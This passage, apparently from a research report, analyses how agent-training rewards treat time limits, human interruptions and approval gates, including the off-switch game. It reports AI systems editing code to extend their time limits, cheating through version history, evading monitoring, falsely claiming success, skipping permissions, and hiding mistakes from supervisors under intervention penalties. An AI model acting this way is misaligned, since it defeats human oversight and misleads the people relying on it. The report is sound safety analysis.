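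Early in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of tokens or turns without submitting anything. The researchers tested the unsubmitted patches and found that about 24.3% of them fixed the problem. So roughly 5% of all attempts, or about six in a batch of 128, had a working solution but scored 0. Song and colleagues attribute this to a lack of confidence. The agent kept re-testing work that was already correct, or wrote its own tests that were stricter than the task required.

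The 24.3% is a lower estimate of what a perfectly timed submission would have earned, because the other attempts may have needed only a few more turns. When Song and colleagues raised the limit from 25 turns in tests, the trained agent's success rate rose until the limit reached about 125, then levelled off.

### How recent pipelines score a cut-off attempt

Three systems besides those of Song and Liu show the range of choices. In *AgentCPM-Explore*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to research questions on the web. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the same for questions that involve images. The mathematics agent in *AgentMath* splits long attempts into parts. The table also includes DeepSWE, a coding agent that Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, based on the description by Song and colleagues.

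| Pipeline | Limits in training | Treatment of an attempt that reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 150 turns, 108,000 tokens, 5,400 seconds | The software submits the current work and multiplies the test result by 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, main run | 100 turns, 131,072 tokens, 5,400 seconds; 32,768 tokens per response | −1 if a single response breaks off midway; 0 for running out of turns, total tokens or time |
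| DeepSWE | Turns, context and time | Reward of 0, and the trainer leaves the attempt out of the update |
| Chen and colleagues | A threshold on turns | The trainer discards failures beyond the threshold and keeps successes |
| Tang and colleagues | 25 turns, later 50 and 75; 128,000 tokens | 0.10 off an unsuccessful attempt if a reasoning turn used up its allowance and produced nothing |
| *AgentMath* | Tokens and tool calls, per segment and overall | At a segment limit the attempt pauses and resumes later; at an overall limit it ends |

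#### Half credit for unfinished work

Song and colleagues' rule requires the training software to submit on the agent's behalf when a run is stopped. If the current patch would pass the tests with probability q, a stop earns q/2 on average, while submitting at that moment earns q. The agent still gains by submitting in time, but half as much as when stops score 0.

The effect on a particular attempt depends on the others in its group. Song and colleagues use groups of four and compare each attempt's reward with the mean of the other three. An attempt that the limit cuts off with a working patch gets a reward of 0.5. Its advantage is +0.5 if the other three all failed, about +0.17 if one succeeded, and about −0.17 if two did. The update therefore makes the whole attempt, including the needless re-testing that used up the turns, more likely on hard problems and less likely on easy ones.

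DeepSWE's developers left such attempts out because of this danger. They argued that an agent can stumble on a correct patch without recognising it, and that a reward would then reinforce whatever it did afterwards. Song and colleagues made the opposite choice, accepting some bad habits so that the agent could learn from the good work. A rule that gave credit only for steps up to the point where the patch first worked could avoid both problems, but the trainer would have to run the tests after many of the agent's edits.

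The rule has a separate treatment for stops unrelated to the agent. If a container (the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run) fails to start, Song and colleagues leave the attempt out of the reward calculation and the update. The agent cannot influence such failures, so excluding these attempts sacrifices little except data.

#### Penalties

Liu and colleagues give −1 to attempts they consider invalid, such as those with a malformed tool call or a response that breaks off midway. Running out of turns, time or total tokens scores 0, like an ordinary failure. They reason that an agent that uses its whole budget has made a real attempt, and that a further penalty would discourage exploration. By the formula in the previous section, the avoidance incentive is v + 1 for a response that breaks off and v for the other limits.

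Liu and colleagues set the −1 penalty to close a loophole that appears when developers also penalise length. Suppose an attempt loses 0.5 for using its whole budget and proportionally less for using part of it. On a problem that the agent solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt that uses all 100 turns averages 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. An attempt that breaks off after two turns loses only 0.01, so without the −1 the agent would score better by getting itself stopped. Their main run had no length penalty, so they say the −1 had almost no effect there and that they kept it to make runs comparable.

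Tang and colleagues chose a milder penalty. A language model grades each final answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. An unsuccessful attempt loses 0.10 if one of its reasoning turns used its whole allowance without calling a tool or giving a correct answer. The total reward cannot fall below 0, so the penalty affects only unsuccessful attempts that earned partial credit.

They also deduct 0.10 for unsuccessful attempts that used fewer than three tools. This discourages giving up early, which is the easiest way to avoid a limit. Chen and colleagues also discourage early finishes by removing very short successes from the training data, although their stated reason is that the model learns little from easy tasks.

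DAPO, the mathematics training method mentioned in the previous section, uses a gradual length penalty. The penalty starts 4,096 tokens before the hard limit of 20,480 and grows steadily from 0 to −1. An answer in that range loses points for length even if it isn't cut off, so training rewards brevity before the limit is reached. The DAPO paper reports accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition as each change was added. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, and the gradual penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%.

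#### Discarding only the failures

Unlike ordinary masking, the rule in *AgentCPM-Explore* discards long failures but keeps long successes. Chen and colleagues argue that when an attempt of many turns fails, the mistake could be anywhere, so penalising every step would punish good steps along with bad ones. They also discard attempts in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the limit. If a slow or broken tool caused the failure, they either discard the attempt or give it a neutral score.

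This gives a struggling agent a reason to continue. Let g be the baseline. If the agent gives a wrong answer before the threshold, its advantage is −g. If it continues past the threshold, its advantage is 1 − g for a success and 0 for a failure, so continuing is better than giving a wrong answer, however low its chance of success. Discarding can favour stalling, as described in the previous section, but the incentive is stronger here because the agent keeps the credit if a late attempt succeeds. Developers may want this persistence in a research agent, but it is less welcome in an agent that should report that it can't find an answer.

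This effect requires failing attempts to run longer than successful ones. In Tang and colleagues' training, incorrect attempts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every training step they plotted.

Training can also discard attempts without any rule about time or context limits. Liu and colleagues let the model generate new attempts while the trainer is still updating it, and they drop an attempt if the model has gone through too many updates since it began. In one run, their software distributed requests unevenly, and one machine had 186 at once while others had 8. Slow attempts held up their groups until whole groups became too old to use. The run lost about 27 attempts per update this way, and fewer than one after the researchers balanced the load. Dropping a whole group doesn't directly reward speed, because no attempt in it gains over another. But it does remove slow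 tasks, which tend to be long, from training.

#### Pausing instead of stopping

*AgentMath* avoids many stops by splitting attempts into segments, each with a budget of tokens and tool calls. If an attempt is unfinished when a segment ends, the training software puts it in a pool and can continue it in a later round. The developers did this for speed, since a few very long attempts would otherwise hold up a whole batch, and they report that rollouts ran 2.2 to 2.5 times faster.

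This kind of pause gives the agent no reason to avoid it. There is no need to estimate the continuation value, because the attempt later resumes and receives its actual reward. The result only approximates that of an uninterrupted attempt, since the model has usually changed slightly by then. The overall limits still apply, and an attempt that reaches one without an answer earns no reward under the accuracy formula, because it has nothing to match against the correct answer. When the answer is correct, the system also adds a bonus for tool calls, up to a maximum, which gives the agent some incentive to move closer to the limit on calls.

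### What the scoring rules taught

An agent may or may not learn the behavior that a scoring rule rewards. The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers change one part of a system and retrain it.

Song and colleagues describe training nearly the same agent under three rules. When cut-off attempts scored 0, the average reward fell and training eventually collapsed, and the same happened under DeepSWE's rule. The reward rose steadily under the third rule, which used forced submission and half credit.

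The avoidance incentive alone doesn't easily explain the collapse under a score of 0, because it should have taught the agent to submit sooner, as it taught the mathematics model of He and colleagues to write shorter answers. One explanation is that the update lowers the probability of everything in a cut-off attempt. If a fifth of attempts contain useful debugging but score 0, the agent may unlearn the debugging before it learns to submit. The incentive reflects the average update, and with four attempts per problem, actual updates can be far from that average.

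The comparison with DeepSWE's rule also has a weakness, because Song and colleagues changed two things at once. Their alternative submits the unfinished work and gives it a positive score. Song and colleagues suggest that the rule worked for DeepSWE because its developers used easier problems and a model with no prior imitation learning. Their own model had first learned to imitate successful attempts by stronger models, excluding any longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, so it had seen many examples of finishing but none of reaching a limit.

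Chen and colleagues found the reverse. When they stopped discarding extremely long failures, their agent got worse, and its behaviour collapsed into a narrow set of repetitive patterns. They attribute this to training that wrongly blamed useful exploration for the failures and so taught the model to avoid it. The two results may be compatible. DeepSWE's rule discards every cut-off attempt, even those that contain a working patch, which made up a quarter of cut-off attempts in Song and colleagues' data. Chen and colleagues discard only failures. Their model was also about an eighth of the size, and they argue that small models tolerate noisy rewards less well.

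Discarding cut-off attempts made cut-offs more common for He and colleagues' mathematics model, and the coding models in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* showed the same trend. For agents that use tools over many turns, the ablations mainly measured reward and the variety of the agent's behaviour, so they do not settle the question. Longer attempts alone would not prove that an agent was stalling. Under half credit, where cut-offs were still penalised, Song and colleagues' agent gradually used more turns as its reward rose, and they think it was exploring and checking more thoroughly.

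Tang and colleagues saw a similar increase when they raised the limit in stages. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps of training, when the limit was 25 turns, to 21.7 in the last five, when it was 75. An agent that had only learned to finish by a fixed turn would not have increased its tool calls. The average was also far below the final limit, so most attempts probably never came near it, and the rule for attempts that reached it had little chance to affect training. When Tang and colleagues trained with a 75-turn limit from the beginning, early results were no better and later ones got worse.

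A penalty can also lose its effect on problems the model no longer trains on. Liu and colleagues removed problems from training once the model had solved them eight times out of eight. They later tested their smaller model on 300 of these problems from one source, with four attempts at each. Of the 1,200 attempts, 3 ended in a malformed call or a broken-off response at step 350, and 28 did at step 500, although these endings still scored −1 in training. Problems from two other sources showed the same pattern. The larger model showed almost no change, so this may be a weakness of small models. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a learned response to a limit is permanent.

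How often an agent finishes can change for reasons unrelated to incentives. When Liu and colleagues tried another public training recipe, the share of attempts that submitted an answer suddenly fell from 96% to 61%, and the reward fell with it. The recovery came two updates later. Both changes were too quick for the agent to have learned and unlearned a strategy. Anyone looking for avoidance in training logs has to rule out this kind of instability first.

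### Rushing near the context limit

The best-known account of a language model hurrying as it nears a limit is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. While rebuilding Devin to use Anthropic's model, Cognition's engineers noticed that the model seemed aware of its own context window. As it approached the limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that little space was left, even when plenty remained. Its estimates were precise but consistently too low.

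Cognition worked around the problem by enabling a context window of one million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, as though it had plenty of room. The space it could use was much the same as before, so its belief about the limit must have caused the rushing.

Outcome rewards could produce such behaviour. Suppose that a thorough repair succeeds 80% of the time if the agent can finish it, a quick patch succeeds 50% of the time, and being cut off scores 0. The quick patch is the better choice if the chance of being cut off during the thorough repair is above 37.5%. An agent that estimates this chance at 60% when it is really 5% will choose the quick patch, which lowers its success rate from 76% to 50%.

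This threshold depends on how the pipeline scores cut-off runs. If it submits unfinished work for half credit, and that work passes the tests three times in ten, a cut-off run scores 0.15 on average. The quick patch then has the higher expected score only if the chance of running out of space is above about 46%. Bootstrapping with an accurate continuation value would remove the threshold, so the thorough repair would always be the better choice. None of these rules would correct the agent's faulty estimate of its remaining space, but scoring cut-offs more generously makes the error less harmful.

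Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether anything like this caused the behaviour that Cognition saw. The model could have picked up the habit from human writing, which is full of people hurrying to meet deadlines. Developers could also have trained it to wrap up its work before the window fills. Evidence from open pipelines doesn't clearly point to rushing. Song and colleagues told their agent after every step how many turns it had left, hoping it would plan better and reach a solution sooner, but its attempts still grew longer over training.

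### Accommodation or avoidance

Cognition described accommodation, in which the model changed its work to fit a limit and left the limit in place. Summarising progress before the window fills is helpful, and abandoning a half-finished repair is a fault, but neither takes control away from the people running the agent. Shorter mathematical answers and the robot that dives for the line don't either.

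*The AI Scientist* (Sakana AI, 2024) contains the clearest report of a system trying to remove a limit. When an experiment ran too long, Sakana AI's automated research system tried to edit its own code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. The system ran on ready-made language models, so the edit can't be traced to any training by Sakana AI that scored timeouts. But it shows that a model can come up with such an edit unprompted, which the previous section identified as a condition for reward to reinforce it.

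The training runs in this section are weak evidence of whether agents would do the same, because the agents had few opportunities to try. Song and colleagues run the agent's commands in containers on separate machines from the model. An agent in such a container cannot change a turn counter that the training program keeps elsewhere. It can only work faster, give up or run out of turns, so whatever it learns about the limit will look like accommodation.

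Agents in similar settings did use other shortcuts when they could reach them. Liu and colleagues gave a coding agent 60 benchmark problems, with access to the project's version history and the internet. It cheated in 19 attempts, mostly by finding the official fix in the history. After they removed the later history and blocked the network, they found no such cases. The cheating had nothing to do with limits, but it makes it hard to assume that an agent would leave an editable timer alone.

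Some cases fall in between. Liu and colleagues stop any single command after 60 seconds. An agent whose test suite takes three minutes could start it in the background and check the results later, as many programmers would. This does no harm if the limit exists to keep the agent from waiting on a frozen command, but it gets around the limit if the purpose is to restrict how much computing the agent uses.

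## People interrupting the agent in the middle of a task

A person interrupts an agent by stepping in while it is still working, without waiting for it to ask a question. The person may want to stop the work for good, take over for a while, or change the task. Each causes a different problem for a pipeline that scores only the final result, as the example of the agent fixing delivery dates in the online shop shows.

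If the developer stops the agent permanently, the unfinished work probably fails the tests and scores 0. Training then reinforces avoiding such stops, as it does with time limits, even when the developer had a good reason to stop the agent.

Suppose instead that the developer takes over, repairs the code and hands control back, raising the agent's chance of success from 20% to 90%. If success earns a reward of 1, that reward credits the whole episode, including the mistakes that led to the takeover, so being rescued raises the agent's expected reward by 0.7. The agent therefore gains by getting into trouble when someone is there to help. A penalty of 0.7 for each takeover would cancel this gain, and a larger penalty would reward the agent for avoiding help.

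Suppose the developer writes, "Leave the display alone and correct the stored dates." If the pipeline keeps the old tests, an agent that ignores the message can still pass and one that obeys may fail, so the score is useful only if the tests change with the task.

### Why people interrupt

An interruption by a person, unlike a timeout, is often a response to something the agent has just done. It is therefore evidence about how good particular steps were, which a single score for the whole episode cannot provide.

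*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public software projects. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work on one message from the user. In about 46% of turns, they let the agent finish and then objected, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt, so people may interrupt longer tasks more often.

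Users sometimes interrupt an agent because their goals have changed. In roughly 5% to 8% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, the user changed goals midway. An interruption for that reason isn't evidence against the work so far, and penalizing it in training would punish the agent for the user's change of mind.

### Driving until the safety driver takes over

Robotics researchers have used interruptions as a training signal for years. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a lane using images from one camera. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. The total reward was therefore the distance the car covered before the driver stepped in.

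When the driver took over, the car received no penalty but stopped earning reward. Kendall and colleagues discounted rewards by 10% per step, so driving on indefinitely at a steady speed had a continuation value of ten steps of reward, which the car lost in a takeover. The incentive to avoid takeovers was deliberate here, since the car could do little to prevent one except drive better.

The tests took place on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers, or one every 22.7 metres. After 35 training episodes and 37 minutes, the trained car needed one. A second version, which first compressed the camera images into a simpler form, needed none after 11 episodes and 15 minutes. These figures are for the best run of each version.

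The safety driver could also "undo" an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, usually because another driver wanted to use the road. This removed the episode and restored the model to its earlier state. Discarding these episodes should create little incentive to seek or avoid being stopped, since the stops had little to do with the agent's driving. A timer in a software pipeline has no such option because it does not record why an attempt was slow.

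Kendall and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of their reward. The agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic, because easy driving leads to fewer takeovers. The training signal also weakens as the agent improves, because takeovers become rarer.

### Penalising the intervention itself

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed the task reward. The step just before an intervention gets −1 and every other step gets 0. They argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, while a car that learns from the penalty can avoid the situation.

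This makes the supervisor's judgement the only definition of good work. A robot that stands still scores 0, the highest possible total, unless the supervisor counts standing still as a mistake.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of interventions matters. In simulation, one artificial supervisor intervened at random. Another usually intervened when the value of its own action, estimated separately, exceeded that of the agent's action by more than a set margin. They also compared their method with HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's corrections. The scores below are averages over supervisors of three skill levels, with 100 being the score of a reference expert.

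| Simulated task | Penalty, interventions at mistakes | Penalty, random interventions | Imitating the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| One-legged hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

The timing of interventions mattered most when the supervisor was poor at the task. With a supervisor that scored about 20 on the walking task, the agent scored 103 if the supervisor intervened at mistakes and 19 if it intervened at random. With a supervisor that scored about 110, the agent did well either way, perhaps because the training data also included the supervisor's own movements.

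Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded every time after six rounds of interaction, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

They prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the supervisor's standard, shortfall of the supervisor's skill) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

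The "standard" is the policy that the supervisor compares the agent with, and the "skill" is how well the supervisor performs the task. The margin δ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the supervisor is likely to step in, ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or the standard, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. Doubling δ to 0.2 raises the term to 4, so the guarantee weakens as the supervisor tolerates larger errors. The guarantee also assumes that the supervisor can tell good actions from bad ones.

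#### Later robots

Many later systems use interventions mainly as examples of what to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts RLIF with HIL-SERL, a robot-training method that stores the person's corrections alongside other demonstrations. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), current systems that combine human corrections with reinforcement learning still use intervention data mostly as examples. If interventions carry no penalty, the robot can learn from the corrections without learning to prevent interventions.

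*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its robot arm learns from the person's corrections and also loses a little reward for the three steps before each takeover, which cover less than half a second. The deduction is 0.05 for the step closest to the takeover, and 0.03 and 0.018 for the two steps before that. Only the first two takeovers of an episode count, so an episode can lose at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure.

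On an easy version of the peg task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, had not settled, and needed help throughout. Without direct training on the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. Even a very small penalty helped, but training directly on the corrections mattered more.

Other recent systems explicitly include a penalty for human intervention, or a prediction of it, in training. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains for the task reward minus a penalty for each intervention. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a robot hand's world model to predict when a person would take over, and uses the prediction to warn the policy. The robot can then learn to avoid a dangerous grip before anyone reacts to it. The same prediction could help an agent avoid supervision, although a robot hand has few ways to do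 that while its operator is watching.

### When fewer interventions mean less oversight

These projects treat a falling intervention rate as progress. For example, in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle needed frequent takeovers at first but completed its route without any by 80,000 training steps. On a short route with an attentive driver, this is good evidence of better driving. In general, though, the number of interventions depends on how many mistakes the agent makes and how many of them the supervisor notices and acts on.

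A penalty of −1 per intervention can reward an agent as much for hiding mistakes as for making fewer. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in 100 attempts and its supervisor catches half of them, so there are 10 interventions. If the agent halves its mistakes and the supervisor still catches half, there are 5 interventions and 5 uncaught mistakes. If the agent makes the same number of mistakes but hides them well enough that the supervisor catches only a quarter, there are also 5 interventions, but 15 uncaught mistakes. The penalty totals −5 in both cases.

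A drop in interventions is more convincing evidence of better work when a measure other than the supervisor's reaction confirms the improvement. Luo and colleagues measured success separately and found that it rose on the pen task as interventions fell. Their simulated supervisor also judged every action by a fixed rule, so the agent could not distract it or give it a misleading report. A developer who reads a summary written by the agent is easier to mislead.

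Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that users don't interrupt coding agents over some serious faults. When the agent wrote nearly all of the code, the committed changes added 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent wrote it together. Yet users interrupted (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) and objected at similar rates regardless of who wrote the code. An agent trained on these reactions would get little feedback that its code was insecure. The comparison is imperfect because the sessions involved different tasks and an automated scanner identified the vulnerabilities.

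Users also kept more of the agent's output when it wrote nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues note that this may be because the work was better or because users checked it less. They also cite the research organisation Transluce, whose analysis of their data found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. Nobody has shown that training on interruptions caused this behaviour, but an intervention penalty could reinforce a habit of exaggerating success.

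Keeping the supervisor's attention constant would help, as would checking a random sample of episodes in which nobody intervened. Without such checks, a trainer cannot tell whether an agent that is interrupted less often has improved, become harder to supervise, or stopped attempting difficult work.

### How well current models handle interruptions

Two recent benchmarks interrupt language models and measure how well they do afterwards. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, used problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They let each model solve a problem without interruption, then reran it and interrupted it at set points between 10% and 90% of the way through the original reasoning.

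Some interruptions forced the model to stop reasoning and answer. Later interruptions generally led to more accurate answers, but models often continued reasoning inside the answer. After early interruptions on hard problems, answers were up to ten times as long as usual, and in programming tasks the extra reasoning often appeared as comments in the code.

Other interruptions were requests to hurry. These did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on harder ones fell by up to 30%. Most of the drop came from what Wu and colleagues call "panic", in which some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer.

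In the remaining tests, the researchers changed the problem partway through, for example by correcting a number. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors that followed involved the model questioning the correction and failing to use it properly. The researchers then added a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on easier mathematics questions but only partly on harder ones and on programming.

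The format of the test may explain some of this distrust. In most of the tests, Wu and colleagues inserted the correction into the model's own reasoning, where user messages do not normally appear. When they sent the correction as a new user message instead, models did better than with the inserted correction alone, though slightly worse than with the added sentence.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on longer tasks with lasting effects. They adapted 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The agent began with an incomplete or incorrect request. At 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, it received a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The agent needed this message to reach the right result.

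When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%), compared with 22 when it never received the message. Agents that didn't receive the message lacked information they needed, so their results are easy to beat. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, completed 36 tasks with the message. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In a typical failure, a user asked for walking and driving times to a university, then changed the starting point partway through the task. The unsuccessful agent did not fully replace the old starting point on the map page, so it reported times for the wrong route. The successful agent changed the starting point and recalculated both times before answering.

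More messages usually helped, since each supplied more of the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 12% after one message to 21% after two, but did no better after three. *IHBench* (2026) runs a related test for voice agents. A simulated user interrupts while the agent is speaking, and the agent must recover its place in the task.

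#### Competence and willingness

These benchmarks measure how well a model works after an interruption, but not whether it lets an interruption take effect when carrying on would earn it a higher score. In Zou and colleagues' tasks, the agent needs the user's message to succeed, so following it never conflicts with scoring well, and an agent that would ignore an order to stop could still get a perfect score.

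The forced answers in Wu and colleagues' tests come closer to a conflict, because the models kept reasoning after they should have stopped. But they still had to produce an answer, and more reasoning may have been their usual way to find one. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and length, so we can't tell from their results whether the models resisted the stop or had poor control over where their reasoning went.

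A test of an agent's willingness to stop needs an instruction that requires it to give something up. For example, a person could tell an agent to stop when its repair is nearly finished, while it can still continue and would still be rewarded if the repair passed its tests. The experimenter would record whether the agent stopped and how quickly. An agent could stop promptly and still handle changed requests poorly, or handle them well but fail to stop.

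### Interruptions in the training of language agents

Published training for language agents seems to include almost no interruptions by people. None of the pipelines described in the previous sections simulates a person who stops the agent, takes over or changes the task. Wu and colleagues leave training with simulated interruptions to future work. They suggest rewarding correct answers and penalising the failures they found, which would train agents to handle interruptions well but would not necessarily make them willing to be interrupted.

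The closest published work, *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), trains the system that interrupts rather than the agent that is interrupted. This system is a program that checks each action a coding agent proposes and can suspend the agent until a person supplies missing information or permission. It is meant to intervene when doing so is likely to improve the final result, so its training depends on what happens to the task after a pause.

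*Pulse* (2026) trains a similar program to interrupt an agent when the user's preferences matter to the task, and tests a penalty for wrong interruptions. When a wrong interruption scored 0, the program interrupted 557 times, and 68.4% of those interruptions were successful. When it scored −1, the program interrupted 346 times, and 81.2% were successful. By these figures, wrong interruptions fell from about 176 to 65, but successful ones also fell, from about 381 to 281. The agent still did better overall on both of the paper's benchmarks. A supervisor trained with such a penalty may let some problems pass to avoid false alarms, which is another way interventions can fall without the agent improving.

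Human interruptions could influence training through records of real use, even if no one designs a rule for them. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100 and suggest that such ratings could help train reward models, which are programs that score an agent's work. They read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, with ratings from 2 to 15, and found that one of the two most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful.

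If a developer used these ratings as rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, some interrupted sessions would score between 0.02 and 0.15, while the average session scores 0.73. For a session with average prospects, the incentive to avoid interruption would be between 0.58 and 0.71. It would be smaller where the user had stopped work that was already failing, but the developer could not tell from the rating alone whether that had happened or the user had changed plans.

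## Approval gates and questions to a human

At an approval gate, the agent causes the stop itself by asking for permission. It can therefore avoid the stop by choosing work that needs no permission, or by going ahead without asking. If training scores only the result, asking can lower the score. Waiting uses up time that the agent may need to finish, and the reviewer may refuse. If the task is impossible without the refused action, the attempt scores 0, however sensible the request was.

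### What a gate costs

Suppose the shop agent can fix the delivery dates by changing the database, which needs approval, or by correcting the display code, which doesn't. The database change passes the tests 90% of the time, and the reviewer approves 80% of requests. If a refusal ends the attempt, this route succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. The display fix is a weaker repair, but it succeeds 78% of the time, so training favours it.

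Now suppose the agent can continue after a refusal and the scoring program accepts another repair. This could be the same display fix, which now succeeds only 70% of the time because the agent has less time left. Asking then leads to success in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of attempts, so the reward now favors asking.

| What the agent does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asks, and a refusal ends the attempt | 72% |
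| Chooses the display fix, which needs no approval | 78% |
| Asks, and falls back on another repair if refused | 86% |
| Changes the database without asking, and nobody checks | 90% |

A fallback that works more than 30% of the time is enough to make asking better than the display fix. Without a fallback, the reviewer would have to approve about 87% of requests for asking to be better. If more than about 9% of attempts run out of time waiting for an answer, the agent does better with the display fix even when a fallback exists.

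A fallback also reduces the reward for persuading the reviewer. Raising the approval rate by 10 percentage points raises the success rate by 9 points without a fallback, but by only 2 points with one. An agent can get more approvals by explaining a change clearly or by leaving out its risks, and a score based on the tests is the same in both cases.

The last row of the table assumes that the changes the reviewer would refuse pass the tests as often as the others. In that case, skipping the gate is better than asking, even with the fallback. If the developers score unapproved changes as failures, they need to catch only about 4.4% of them to make asking better. Without the fallback, they would need to catch more than 13% to make the display fix better than skipping the gate.

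### What outcome scores miss

τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, scores an attempt by whether the database ends in the expected state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorted 1,730 failed attempts by the agent's final message. In 616 of them, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. In 753, it admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer to a person, or asked a question such as "shall I proceed?" The sorting relied on matching phrases, so the counts are approximate, but every one of these attempts scored 0. Training on this score would give an agent no reason to prefer asking to making a false claim.

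An agent can also complete a task without the permissions it needed. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on simulated cases in which a patient needs help getting care. Its software checked at each action whether the agent had the necessary permission. In 164 (18%) of the 921 attempts that reached every required outcome, the agent lacked a permission at some point. A reward based only on outcomes would have given those 164 attempts full credit. Most permission failures in the benchmark concerned the patient's consent.

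*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that 48 of 58 attempts with a perfect τ²-bench score broke at least one rule. One very common violation was sending a message and calling a tool at the same time, which makes the figure less alarming. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a correct result that violates mandatory constraints a "corrupt success". Researchers and companies have documented agents acting without permission in tests and in real systems.

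Designers can set up outcome scoring to accept a refusal. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. If developers accept "did nothing" as a fallback after a refusal, they also need to check that the agent made a reasonable request, or training may reward giving up.

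### The off-switch game

Besides allowing or blocking the work, the reviewer's answer can give the agent information about whether the work is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this in *The Off-Switch Game* to show when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working.

In the model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U, which can be negative. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to get the most value for the human.

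A rational human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. If E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, and the two sides are equal if it is sure of U's sign.

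For example, suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

#### When waiting stops being better

The result depends on the human's answer being informative. If the human approved 80% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than acting at once. If the human only makes occasional mistakes, and is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, waiting in this example remains better until the error rate reaches one third.

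Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement. A robot that is certain of the utility U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, they derive

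gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs, and π′ measures how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as U rises. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's approval depends more strongly on the action's real value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the normal distribution and the original model of human error are typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

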